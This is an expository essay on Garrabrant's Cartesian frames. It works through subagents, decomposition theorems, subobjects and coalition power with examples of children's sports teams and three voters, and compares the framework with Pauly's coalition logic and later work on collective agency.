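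The prisoner's dilemma gives a second example. Suppose Alice can also toss a coin, cooperating on heads and defecting on tails. Each column splits in two, because an environment now has to specify how the coin lands:

| Alice | Bob cooperates, heads | Bob cooperates, tails | Bob defects, heads | Bob defects, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| toss the coin | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

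If Alice commits to not tossing the coin, she is back in the original game, so the original frame is a subagent of the frame with the coin. In the other direction, one morphism maps the coin toss to cooperating and covers the two columns where the coin lands heads, and another maps it to defecting and covers the two where it lands tails. The frames are therefore subagents of each other. The same is true of the agent who picks the weather and the one who can also leave it to chance.

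Garrabrant informally conjectures, without offering a proof, that all finite examples are of this kind. He suggests that two finite frames are subagents of each other if and only if you can get from one to the other by something like adding and deleting mixed strategies for the agent.

For infinite frames the conjecture is false. His counterexample uses three worlds, x, y and z. The first column of the matrix contains only z. Each later column contains one x and one y, in rows of their own, and z everywhere else:

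| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | z | x | z | z | … |
| row 2 | z | y | z | z | … |
| row 3 | z | z | x | z | … |
| row 4 | z | z | y | z | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

Suppose the agent commits to not using row 1. Column 1 then contains a y but no x, unlike any column before, so the new frame is not equivalent to the old one. If she also gives up row 2, column 1 contains only z and merges with column 0. The remaining rows and columns have the same pattern as at the start, so giving up options twice has returned her to her original frame.

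Each frame is thus an additive subagent of the other, without any multiplicative step. Mixed strategies can't account for this. In each column, a mixture has to match at least one of the rows being mixed. Only row 1 has an x in column 1, so it can't be a mixture of the other rows.

There are also trivial examples, such as ⊤ and null. Neither has any environments, so each meets the condition on environments automatically and is a subagent of every frame. Apart from these, Garrabrant knows of no examples that look qualitatively different from the dessert and the infinite matrix, and he has no simple description of when two frames are subagents of each other.

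## Children choosing between baseball and football

Alice and the dessert team are subagents of each other only in a general sense of "subagent" that covers both team members and agents who have made a commitment. Garrabrant has an example that needs both kinds of subagent. A group of children is about to play against another group and has to choose between baseball and football. If the group commits to football, it becomes a football team, and Alice becomes a member of that team. The question is how Alice the football player relates to the group that hasn't decided yet.

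### A small match

Garrabrant describes the example without numbers. To get a matrix, suppose that Alice and Bob are the whole group. In football, each of them attacks on the left or on the right, and their opponents guard one side. A child scores one goal on the unguarded side and none on the guarded side. In baseball, the opponents are so weak that the score depends only on how Alice and Bob bat: 3 runs if both are cautious, 4 if one takes risks and 5 if both do. A world is a score from 0 to 5, and the undecided group has this frame:

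| Undecided group | opponents guard left | opponents guard right |
|---|---|---|
| football, both attack left | 0 | 2 |
| football, one on each side | 1 | 1 |
| football, both attack right | 2 | 0 |
| baseball, both cautious | 3 | 3 |
| baseball, one takes risks | 4 | 4 |
| baseball, both take risks | 5 | 5 |

The second and fifth rows each stand for two options with identical entries. The matrix is the sum of a football frame and a baseball frame. It has no spurious columns, because the baseball frame has only one column once we merge duplicates.

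If the group plays football, Bob's move is part of Alice's environment:

| Alice at football | Bob left, guard left | Bob left, guard right | Bob right, guard left | Bob right, guard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack left | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| attack right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseball frame, Alice's rows are (3, 4) for batting cautiously and (4, 5) for taking risks, and each column is a way Bob might bat. Garrabrant stresses that Alice the football player and Alice the baseball player need separate frames because they have different options and environments.

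Alice the football player isn't an additive subagent of the undecided group, because her frame has four different columns and deleting rows from the group's two-column matrix can't produce them. She isn't a multiplicative subagent either, because a team and its members must have the same worlds, and her frame is missing worlds 3, 4 and 5.

### Three definitions of a subagent

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant gives three equivalent definitions of "C is a subagent of D", written C ◃ D.

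The **covering definition** is the easiest to check. It keeps only the first half of the morphism test for team members. Every column e of C must equal h(f) for some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some column f of D.

Each of Bob's moves gives one morphism for Alice. If Bob attacks on the left, g sends her "attack left" to "both attack left" and her "attack right" to "one on each side". The function h sends each column of the group's frame to the column of hers in which Bob attacks left and the opponents guard the same side as in the group's column. This reaches her first two columns. The morphism for Bob attacking on the right reaches the other two, so she is a subagent of the undecided group.

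The **currying definition** requires C to be equivalent to D°(M) for some frame M whose entries are options of D. It drops both the single column required for additive subagents and the requirement for multiplicative subagents that every option of D appears. Here M is:

| | Bob attacks left | Bob attacks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attacks left | both attack left | one on each side |
| Alice attacks right | one on each side | both attack right |

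Garrabrant describes M as a game whose outcome helps decide what the larger agent does. M shows only Alice and her teammates, while Alice's own frame also includes the opponents. Replacing each entry of M with its row in the group's matrix turns each column of M into two columns and produces Alice's frame.

The **categorical definition** uses only morphisms. It requires every morphism φ from C to ⊥ to factor through D, meaning that φ equals some morphism φ₀ from C to D followed by some morphism φ₁ from D to ⊥.

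The morphisms from C to ⊥ are the columns of C. The frame ⊥ has one environment, so a morphism to it picks one column e of C and has to send each option a to the world a · e. Take Alice's second column, in which Bob attacks left and the opponents guard right. Its morphism sends "attack left" to 2 and "attack right" to 1. To factor this morphism through the group, we first use the morphism for Bob attacking left, which turns her two moves into "both attack left" and "one on each side". We then use the group's column "opponents guard right", which turns these into 2 and 1.

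The same step shows that the categorical and covering definitions agree. If φ₁ is the column f of D and φ₀ is the morphism (g, h), then composing them gives the column h(f) of C.

To get from covering to currying, Garrabrant builds M from all the morphisms from C to D. Its options are those of C, its environments are these morphisms, and its entry for a and (g, h) is g(a). In D°(M), the column for (g, h) and f has the entries g(a) ⋆ f, which equal a · h(f), so it is a copy of the column h(f) in C. The covering condition guarantees that every column of C appears. Conversely, each column of any M gives a morphism from D°(M) to D, and together these morphisms reach every column of D°(M).

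For Alice, the construction gives an M with four columns instead of two. The two extra morphisms swap left and right, which the definition allows because a score doesn't record who attacked where. D°(M) then has eight columns, which merge into her original four.

### One concept or two?

Garrabrant makes the philosophical claim that we should think of a member of a team and an agent after a commitment primarily as two cases of one concept. His main reason is that the categorical definition covers both in one simple sentence that mentions neither teams nor commitments. He also recalls that in early drafts of *Embedded Agency*, an earlier sequence of his, he used the word "subagent" in the titles of two sections. One became "Subsystem Alignment", about the parts of an agent, and the other became "Robust Delegation", about handing decisions to a successor.

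He presents the definition's simplicity as only partial support for it. That seems right, because a short definition can also cover cases that nobody had in mind. For instance, he proves that a frame is a subagent of an agent who freely chooses a world from S exactly when all the frame's worlds lie in S. Alice the football player is therefore a subagent of a match-fixer who can choose any score from 0 to 2. Her frame contains all three scores, so she also counts as a member of the match-fixer's "team".

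He also notes that the word "precommitment" suggests someone deliberating over time, while the mathematical operation only deletes rows. The children have to rule out baseball, but they don't have to promise each other anything.

### Commit first, then join the team

By Garrabrant's first decomposition theorem, C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some frame K that is an additive subagent of D. This is a stronger reason to treat additive and multiplicative subagents together.

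To prove it, suppose C is a subagent of D, so that C ≃ D°(M) for some M. Let B′ be the set of options of D that appear in M, and let K be the matrix of D with only the rows in B′.

- K is an additive subagent of D, because we got it by deleting rows.
- M is also a frame over the options of K, and every option of K appears in it. Feeding M into K gives the same matrix as feeding it into D, so C ≃ K°(M), and C is a multiplicative subagent of K.

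For the other direction, both special kinds of subagent are subagents in the general sense, so we only need to show that the general relation is transitive. Suppose C is a subagent of K and K is a subagent of D. For any column e of C, some morphism from C to K sends a column k of K to e, and some morphism from K to D sends a column f of D to k. Composing these morphisms gives a morphism from C to D that sends f to e.

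In the children's case, the entries of M are the three football options. Keeping only those rows of the group's matrix gives:

| Group committed to football | opponents guard left | opponents guard right |
|---|---|---|
| both attack left | 0 | 2 |
| one on each side | 1 | 1 |
| both attack right | 2 | 0 |

The group becomes this team by ruling out baseball, and Alice is a member of the team with Bob as her sister.

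Garrabrant also restates the argument by treating M as a function from Alice's moves to the group's options, whose result depends on Bob as well. Any such function splits into two parts. The first is the team, a function that reaches every option in a smaller set, and the second is the commitment, which is the inclusion of that set in the larger one.

The theorem supports his claim because it leaves little choice about how to combine the two concepts. Any transitive relation that includes both team members and committed agents must include every two-step case like Alice's, and by the theorem there are no other cases of subagents. The general subagent relation is therefore the smallest transitive relation that contains both kinds. But the theorem also shows that we can always separate the two kinds again, so it doesn't settle which of them, if either, we should treat as basic.

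### More than one way to take it apart

Given only Alice's frame and the group's frame, K need not be unique. Consider another frame over the group's options:

| | first column | second column |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attacks left | both attack left | one on each side |
| Alice attacks right | one on each side | both attack left |

The first column of the second M produces (0, 1) and (2, 1) in the group's matrix, and its second column produces (1, 0) and (1, 2). These are Alice's four columns again, but here K has only two rows, so it describes a group that has ruled out both baseball and attacking together on the right. If the worlds recorded who attacked where, this M would no longer give Alice's frame. When the worlds record only scores, Garrabrant's construction from all the morphisms at least gives the largest possible K, which here is the whole football team.

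The order of the two steps matters too. Suppose Bob will choose the sport but hasn't yet. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that the theory starts from actions an agent can freely choose, and Alice can't choose the sport. She can only have a plan for each sport, so her frame is the product of her football frame and her baseball frame, with 2 × 2 = 4 plans and 4 + 2 = 6 columns. This Alice is a member of the undecided group because her plans and Bob's choices together reach everything the group can do.

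When Bob chooses football, only the four football columns of Alice's frame remain. Her plans for baseball no longer make a difference, and merging duplicate rows gives the frame for Alice as a football player. Bob's choice is therefore a commitment for the group but an assumption for Alice.

Joining first and committing afterwards is formally possible. We can give Alice the football player extra options that let her impose any of the six options in the group's table on Bob. She then counts as a member of the undecided group, and she becomes the ordinary football player again if she gives up those extra options. The same construction works for any subagent with at least one environment, but nothing in the story suggests that Alice has this power over Bob. Garrabrant acknowledges that even his own order may be less natural in other examples.

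### One assumption and one commitment

The second decomposition theorem does the same for morphisms. There is a morphism from C to D exactly when some frame K is equivalent both to C with some columns deleted (an assumption) and to D with some rows deleted (a commitment).

Given a morphism (g, h), we can build K from the options of C and the environments of D:

K = (A, F, ⋄), where a ⋄ f = g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f).

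The two expressions are equal because (g, h) is a morphism. By the first expression, row a of K is row g(a) of D, so K is equivalent to D with only the rows that g reaches. By the second, column f of K is column h(f) of C, so K is equivalent to C with only the columns that h reaches. Conversely, every assumption and every commitment comes with a morphism, and these morphisms combine into a morphism from C to D.

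For the morphism in which Bob attacks left, K pairs Alice's moves with the group's columns:

| Alice, with Bob on the left | opponents guard left | opponents guard right |
|---|---|---|
| attack left | 0 | 2 |
| attack right | 1 | 1 |

Alice's frame becomes this matrix if she assumes that Bob attacks left. The group's frame becomes it if the group commits to putting at least one child on the left in football. If we read the morphism as an interface, K is the matrix of Alice playing the group's game.

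A morphism needs only one such K, but a subagent needs enough of them to cover all its columns. For example, the driver with two roads has a morphism to the frame whose only entry is 5, but she isn't a subagent of it because no such morphism reaches her columns for rain and sun.

The same difference arises for promises. An agent can ensure S if there is a morphism from the promise frame 1_S to her frame. For 1_S to be a subagent as well, every world in S has to remain in the matrix after we delete all rows that aren't entirely in S, as Garrabrant confirmed in reply to a reader's question under his post. The undecided group can ensure {1, 2} by putting one child on each side. But that is the group's only row within {1, 2}, and it contains no 2, so the promise frame for {1, 2} isn't a subagent of the group. The promise frame for {0, 1, 2} is a subagent, because the three football rows contain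 all three scores. That frame describes a spectator who knows only that the children will play football.

### The stricter notion of a subobject

Category theory already has a general notion of a part, called a subobject. *A general theory of sub things* (Cook, 2022) explains it by starting from subsets. If A is a subset of B, the function that sends each element of A to itself in B is one-to-one. Definitions in category theory don't refer to the elements of an object, so monomorphisms take the place of one-to-one functions. A morphism φ is a monomorphism if any two different morphisms into its starting object remain different when we follow each with φ. A subobject of B is an object together with a monomorphism from it to B.

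A commenter on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* with a background in category theory objected that Garrabrant's subagent relation differs from the standard notion of a subobject. The commenter wrote that a monomorphism from a frame C to a frame D is a morphism (g, h) in which g sends different options to different options and h reaches every column of C. Such a morphism meets the covering condition by itself, so every subobject is a subagent. The commenter concluded that the standard notion is strictly stronger and gave ⊤ as the most conspicuous case where the two differ.

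The description of monomorphisms is correct. If h misses a column e of C, then some frame without options has two morphisms to C that differ only in where they send e, and following them with (g, h) makes them equal. If h reaches every column but g sends two options to the same option, those two must be duplicates. Two morphisms to C that differ only in which duplicate they use then also become equal when followed by (g, h).

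Alice is a more important example than ⊤ of how the two notions differ. Her football frame has four columns and the undecided group's has two, so no function h from the group's columns can reach all of hers. She isn't a subobject of the undecided group or even of the football team. The standard notion excludes most ordinary team members, because moving the teammates into the environment usually creates columns that the team's frame didn't have.

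If we ignore duplicates, subobjects are exactly additive subagents. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives a version of the additive relation that requires a single morphism from C to D to reach every column of C, or a duplicate of it. Every monomorphism does this. Conversely, if an agent commits to some of her rows, sending each of these rows and each column to itself gives a monomorphism.

The commenter described the standard notion as slightly broader than commitment, in that the smaller agent has fewer options and may also be unable to distinguish some environments of the larger frame. But if h sends two columns f and f′ of D to the same column of C, then g(a) ⋆ f and g(a) ⋆ f′ both equal a · h(f) for every option a of C. The two columns therefore agree on every option the smaller agent has kept, so treating them as one only removes duplicates.

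| Smaller frame | Larger frame | Subagent? | Subobject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| group committed to football | undecided group | yes | yes |
| Alice at football | group committed to football | yes | no |
| spectator at the football match | undecided group | yes | no |
| any finite frame with one option listed twice | the same frame with it listed once | yes | no |
| ⊤ | any frame with at least one environment | yes | no |

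One advantage of the stricter notion is that two finite frames that are subobjects of each other are the same up to the names of rows and columns, as the commenter points out. The dessert example therefore has no counterpart, but the infinite matrix does, because it needs only commitments. A disadvantage is that adding a duplicate row can change whether one frame is a subobject of another, whereas Garrabrant's relation gives the same result for equivalent frames.

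The commenter asked what Garrabrant thought of the comparison and wondered whether he had avoided the stricter notion deliberately, since he writes of subagents instead of subframes. Garrabrant answered the reader who asked about promises but did not reply to this comment. The post says he wanted one concept to cover both the football player and the committed agent, which would explain his choice, since the standard notion covers only the committed agent.

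The commenter's own example, ⊤, is harder to defend as a subagent. Garrabrant calls it a universal subagent, although it is also the strongest frame. A subagent with at least one environment is never stronger than the larger agent, because the covering condition guarantees a morphism from the subagent to the larger agent. ⊤ has no environments to cover, so the condition guarantees no morphism, and none exists from ⊤ to the children's frame.

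The first decomposition theorem still applies to ⊤. The frame M has one option and no columns, so none of the group's options appear in it. K therefore has no rows and is equivalent to 0, the weakest frame. This means the children have to give up every option in both sports before ⊤ can be found inside the undecided group. ⊤ is then a player on the team that remains. Each of this player's columns would have to include a move by the player's teammates, but they have no moves, so there are no columns.

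## What a coalition of voters can bring about

To measure what the members of a coalition gain by acting together, we compare what each can ensure alone with what they can ensure as a group. The subagent relation doesn't measure this gain, though we can use it to check whether one agent is part of another.

Under majority rule, neither Jack nor Kate can guarantee or prevent a party alone, because the other two voters might outvote them. When Jack and Kate vote as a team, only Luke's vote remains uncertain:

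| Jack and Kate | Luke votes against | Luke votes for |
|---|---|---|
| both for | 1 | 1 |
| only Jack for | 0 | 1 |
| only Kate for | 0 | 1 |
| both against | 0 | 0 |

The top row contains only ones, so the pair can ensure {1}, a party. The bottom row contains only zeros, so they can also ensure {0}.

Jack and Kate's party frames record only whether there is a party. In the six-column tensor of these frames, the pair can ensure neither a party nor the absence of one, because the column "never happens" has a 0 in every row and the column "always happens" has a 1 in every row. The columns in which Jack or Kate is dictator are also spurious under majority rule, but they don't reduce what the pair can ensure here, because a dictator who belongs to the team votes with it.

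Since deleting columns never makes an agent weaker, spurious environments can understate what a coalition can ensure, but they can't overstate it.

The mistake is easier to see with all three voters on the team. The tensor of their party frames has 20 columns, and in one of them the party never happens, which would mean that even a unanimous electorate can't guarantee a party. This is wrong under majority rule, and also under the rule with a coin and a random dictator, for which the tensor of two voters was exact. Only the method of decision is then undetermined, so the real frame under the coin rule has four columns, and a unanimous vote for the party succeeds in all of them.

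| Who acts together | Majority rule | Coin rule | Tensor of the party frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| one voter | decides nothing | decides nothing | decides nothing |
| two voters | can guarantee or prevent a party | decide nothing | decide nothing |
| three voters | can guarantee or prevent a party | can guarantee or prevent a party | decide nothing |

Sub-tensors leave the question open. Jack's and Kate's party frames have 40 of them, and what the pair can do depends on whether a sub-tensor keeps the column "never happens", the column "always happens", or both:

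| What Jack and Kate can do together | Sub-tensors |
|---|---|
| guarantee a party and prevent one | 7 |
| only guarantee one | 10 |
| only prevent one | 10 |
| neither | 13 |

### Adding up guarantees

The members' frames do set a minimum for what the team can ensure. If the agent of C can ensure S with option a, and the agent of D can ensure T with option b, then the team can ensure S ∩ T, the set of worlds in both, with option (a, b). In any environment (g, h) of a tensor or sub-tensor, this option leads to the world a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a), which is in S because it comes from row a of C and in T because it comes from row b of D.

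If S and T share no world, such an environment can't exist. This generalizes the earlier result about agents who overlap.

With full records of the votes, Jack can ensure that his initial appears and Kate can ensure that hers does, so together they can ensure {JK, JKL}. With party frames, each of them can ensure only {0, 1}, so the minimum is also {0, 1}. All 40 sub-tensors meet this minimum, so it doesn't help us choose among them.

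A team may also be able to ensure more than the minimum. If worlds record only the number of votes for the party, Jack can ensure {1, 2, 3} by voting for it, and so can Kate. The two sets are the same, so the minimum is also {1, 2, 3}. But the tensor row in which both vote for the party contains only 2 and 3. The tensor can give this smaller set because it uses all of both matrices, including which worlds appear together in a column, while lists of what each member can ensure leave that information out.

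### Power in a fixed game

Game theorists call this minimum superadditivity. Pauly (2001) studies it in *Logic for Social Software* using effectivity functions, a tool from social choice theory. An effectivity function E gives, for every coalition C of players, the sets of outcomes that C can force. E is superadditive if any two coalitions C and D with no members in common can together force X ∩ Y whenever C can force X and D can force Y.

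Effectivity functions can come from a strategic game, which specifies the players, each player's strategies and the outcome of every combination of strategies. A coalition can force X if its members have a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever the other players do. This matches the definition of "ensure" for frames. Any coalition in the game has a frame, with the members' joint strategies as rows and the other players' joint strategies as columns. If two coalitions share no members, the frame of their union is equivalent to a sub-tensor of their frames, so superadditivity follows from the argument above.

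Pauly's main theorem about group power says that an effectivity function comes from a strategic game exactly when it meets four conditions, provided that a coalition that can force a set can also force any larger set:

- No coalition can force the empty set.
- Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes.
- If the coalition without members can't force the outcome to lie outside X, then all the players together can force X.
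- The function is superadditive.

In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found a mistake in the proof. With infinite games, a function can meet the conditions even though no game matches it. Votes among three people are finite, so the correction doesn't affect them.

The third condition shows what is wrong with the tensor of all three voters. Nothing rules out a party in advance, so all the players together should be able to force one, but in the tensor they can't. The condition depends on the assumption that nobody outside the coalition can interfere once every player has joined. That assumption isn't built into the tensor, because nothing in the three frames shows that these are all the voters.

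Superadditivity also limits the power of individuals. Pauly proves that if each set the whole group can force can also be forced by some individual, the game must be a dictatorship. For example, if the group can choose either a party or no party, this assumption means that someone can force a party and someone can force no party. If these were different people, together they could force the empty set, which the first condition forbids, so the same person must be able to do both. Under majority rule, no individual can force or prevent a party, so only groups can decide.

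Larger coalitions can force at least as much as smaller ones in these games, but Pauly describes a case where this seems to fail. A team of football-playing robots may lose its ability to win when a broken robot joins and always blocks the opponents' goal. He adds that modelling the case differently may avoid the problem. With frames, the result depends on where the broken robot was before it joined. If it was on the pitch as part of the team's environment, it was already blocking the goal, so the team loses nothing when it joins. If it comes onto the pitch only by joining, the team's old frame described a different match.

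In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), Pauly turns these ideas into a formal language called coalition logic. Each state of the world has a game that determines the next state, and the formula [C]φ means that coalition C can bring about φ in the next state. Superadditivity lets us infer [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ) from [C]φ and [D]ψ if C and D have no common member. Deciding whether a formula can be true at all is PSPACE-complete. If coalitions could not combine strategies, the problem would be NP-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier.

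Coalition logic starts from a fixed set of players and a game that already includes all of them, so the question of how Jack's frame relates to Kate's does not arise. Garrabrant's operations start from the members and construct the game, or at least the possible games, from them.

An effectivity function covers every coalition, but it contains less information about each one than a frame does. Suppose a party happens if and only if an odd number of people vote for it. No single voter or pair can force either outcome, because the remaining votes can always change the result, while all three voters can force either one. The coin rule gives the same effectivity function if we count the coin as part of the environment. But of these two rules, only the odd-number rule allows a vote for the party to prevent it. Jack's frames show this difference, since only the odd-number rule gives him the column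 (0, 1).

| Pair of voting rules | Is each voter's party frame the same? | Is the effectivity function the same? |
|---|---|---|
| majority rule and coin rule | yes | no |
| coin rule and odd-number rule | no | yes |

Pauly's dissertation also studies Game Logic, a language with operations on games. The operations include playing one game after another, choosing between games and exchanging the players' roles. Choice resembles the sum of frames, and exchanging roles resembles the dual. But Game Logic concerns two-player games, and none of these three operations turns two players into one the way the tensor does.

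### Groups as rational agents

Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help philosophers compare individual and group rationality. They refer to the "independence thesis" that rational individuals may form irrational groups, and irrational individuals may form rational ones. Philosophers have tested it by asking whether learning strategies that work for people in isolation also work in groups. In that research, a group counts as rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no actions of its own. A frame gives the group its own set of actions, so the same standard, such as maximizing expected utility, could apply to the sales department, the corporation and the personal assistant.

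But the theory still lacks the probabilities and utilities that this standard requires. Garrabrant and colleagues expect utilities to be easier to add than probabilities.

For a single agent this is easy, because we can replace each world with a number, as in the driver's matrix. In a team, the players need common worlds, and each player needs their own utility function on them. Suppose instead that we write Alice's frame in the prisoner's dilemma in terms of her payoffs and Bob's in terms of his. Alice can ensure {0, 2} by cooperating, and Bob can ensure {1, 3} by defecting. If we treat equal numbers as equal worlds, these sets share no world, so the tensor has no environments.

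If a world records both payoffs, and Bob's payoffs mirror Alice's, the tensor is correct and has a single column:

| Alice and Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| only Alice cooperates | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| only Bob cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Together, the two players can ensure any of the four results, including mutual cooperation. But if each wants the highest payoff for themselves, both defect, because a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. If we judge the pair by their total payoff, two rational individuals have formed an irrational group, as the independence thesis allows.

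We chose to judge the group by its total payoff, and a different standard gives a different verdict. If the group's aim were to maximize Alice's payoff, the best option would be for only Bob to cooperate. To call a group rational, we need a ranking of worlds for the group, and if that ranking has to come from the members' preferences, we return to the problem that Arrow's theorem addresses. Combining the members' actions instead of their preferences only postpones this problem.

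The frame also shows only what the members could do if they acted as a team, not whether they would agree to. Jack and Kate can guarantee a party under majority rule even if Kate hates parties, because "both for" is still one of the pair's rows. Coalition logic has the same limitation, since Pauly's games specify outcomes but not the players' preferences.

### Members who want something else

Garrabrant and colleagues ask whether the members' values match the group's, how sensitive the group's success is to members whose values differ, and which members are most important to keep aligned. We can't answer the first question with frames, but we can get a worst-case answer to the other two by moving a member whose values differ into the environment and checking what the rest can still ensure.

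| Group and aim | Members it can lose | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| three voters who want a party, majority rule | one | any two |
| three voters who want a party, coin rule | none | everyone |
| three voters who want a party, Luke is dictator | Jack and Kate | Luke |
| two people with buttons who want the Earth to survive | none | both |

We need the real frames to fill in this table, because in the tensor of the three party frames the voters can't guarantee a party even when no one is lost. The test also treats every lost member as an opponent who might do the most damaging thing available, so it doesn't distinguish a colleague who cares more about her lunch break than about the company's profits from a saboteur.

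### Probable success

Because the theory has no probabilities, it also leaves out some of what a coalition gains. Under the coin rule, Jack can't guarantee a party either alone or with Kate, so by this measure they gain nothing by joining forces. But suppose that the coin is fair, that each voter is equally likely to become dictator, and that anyone outside the team votes for the party with probability 1/2.

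If Jack votes for the party alone, it fails in three ways:

- The majority decides, and Kate and Luke both vote against: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.
- Kate becomes dictator and votes against: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.
- Luke becomes dictator and votes against: 1/12.

The party therefore happens with probability 17/24, or about 71%. If Jack and Kate both vote for it, it fails only if Luke becomes dictator and votes against it, so the probability rises to 11/12, or about 92%. Under majority rule, the corresponding figures are 75% and 100%, and only the 100% meets the test for what an agent can ensure.

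*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) proposes a measure that allows for such cases. It adapts Cartesian frames to worlds with many agents to model the characters that a language model simulates. An agent can "manage" a set of worlds if it can bring that set about with at least a given certainty, provided the other agents behave in particular ways. If we applied a 90% threshold to coalitions, Jack and Kate together would pass under the coin rule, but Jack alone would not.

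Marks combines the agents in a "Cartesian object", an array with a separate dimension for each agent, rather than with Garrabrant's operations. He mentions sums and products of frames as the existing method, but the tensor would be a closer comparison, since the agents all act at once. For Jack, Kate and Luke, the object would be a 2 × 2 × 2 box with one voting record in each cell. The box avoids the tensor's spurious columns only because someone has already filled in every cell. Pauly's games are similar in that they include all the players from the start.

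### Which groups count as agents

Any two people whose options combine freely can have a team frame, even if they have never met. A stricter test of whether a group is an agent could be based on how the group behaves. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take this approach in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, using causal models of games rather than Cartesian frames. They treat a group as a collective agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

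Their example is a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict the reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward, but we can model the whole system as a single agent that does. The group's goal then differs from the goals of both members. Frames can't express this difference because they contain no goals.

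The definition needs a safeguard, because anything counts as rational if we assume it is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it acts differently in response to some change in its circumstances. They also use their framework to measure how far different voting mechanisms turn the voters into a collective agent.

Suppose Jack always votes for the party and Kate always votes against it, whatever the rules and whatever Luke does. Under majority rule, Luke then decides every vote. Jack and Kate's team frame still has the row "both for", so they count as able to guarantee a party. By the 2026 definition, however, they are at most a trivial agent, because their joint behaviour never changes.
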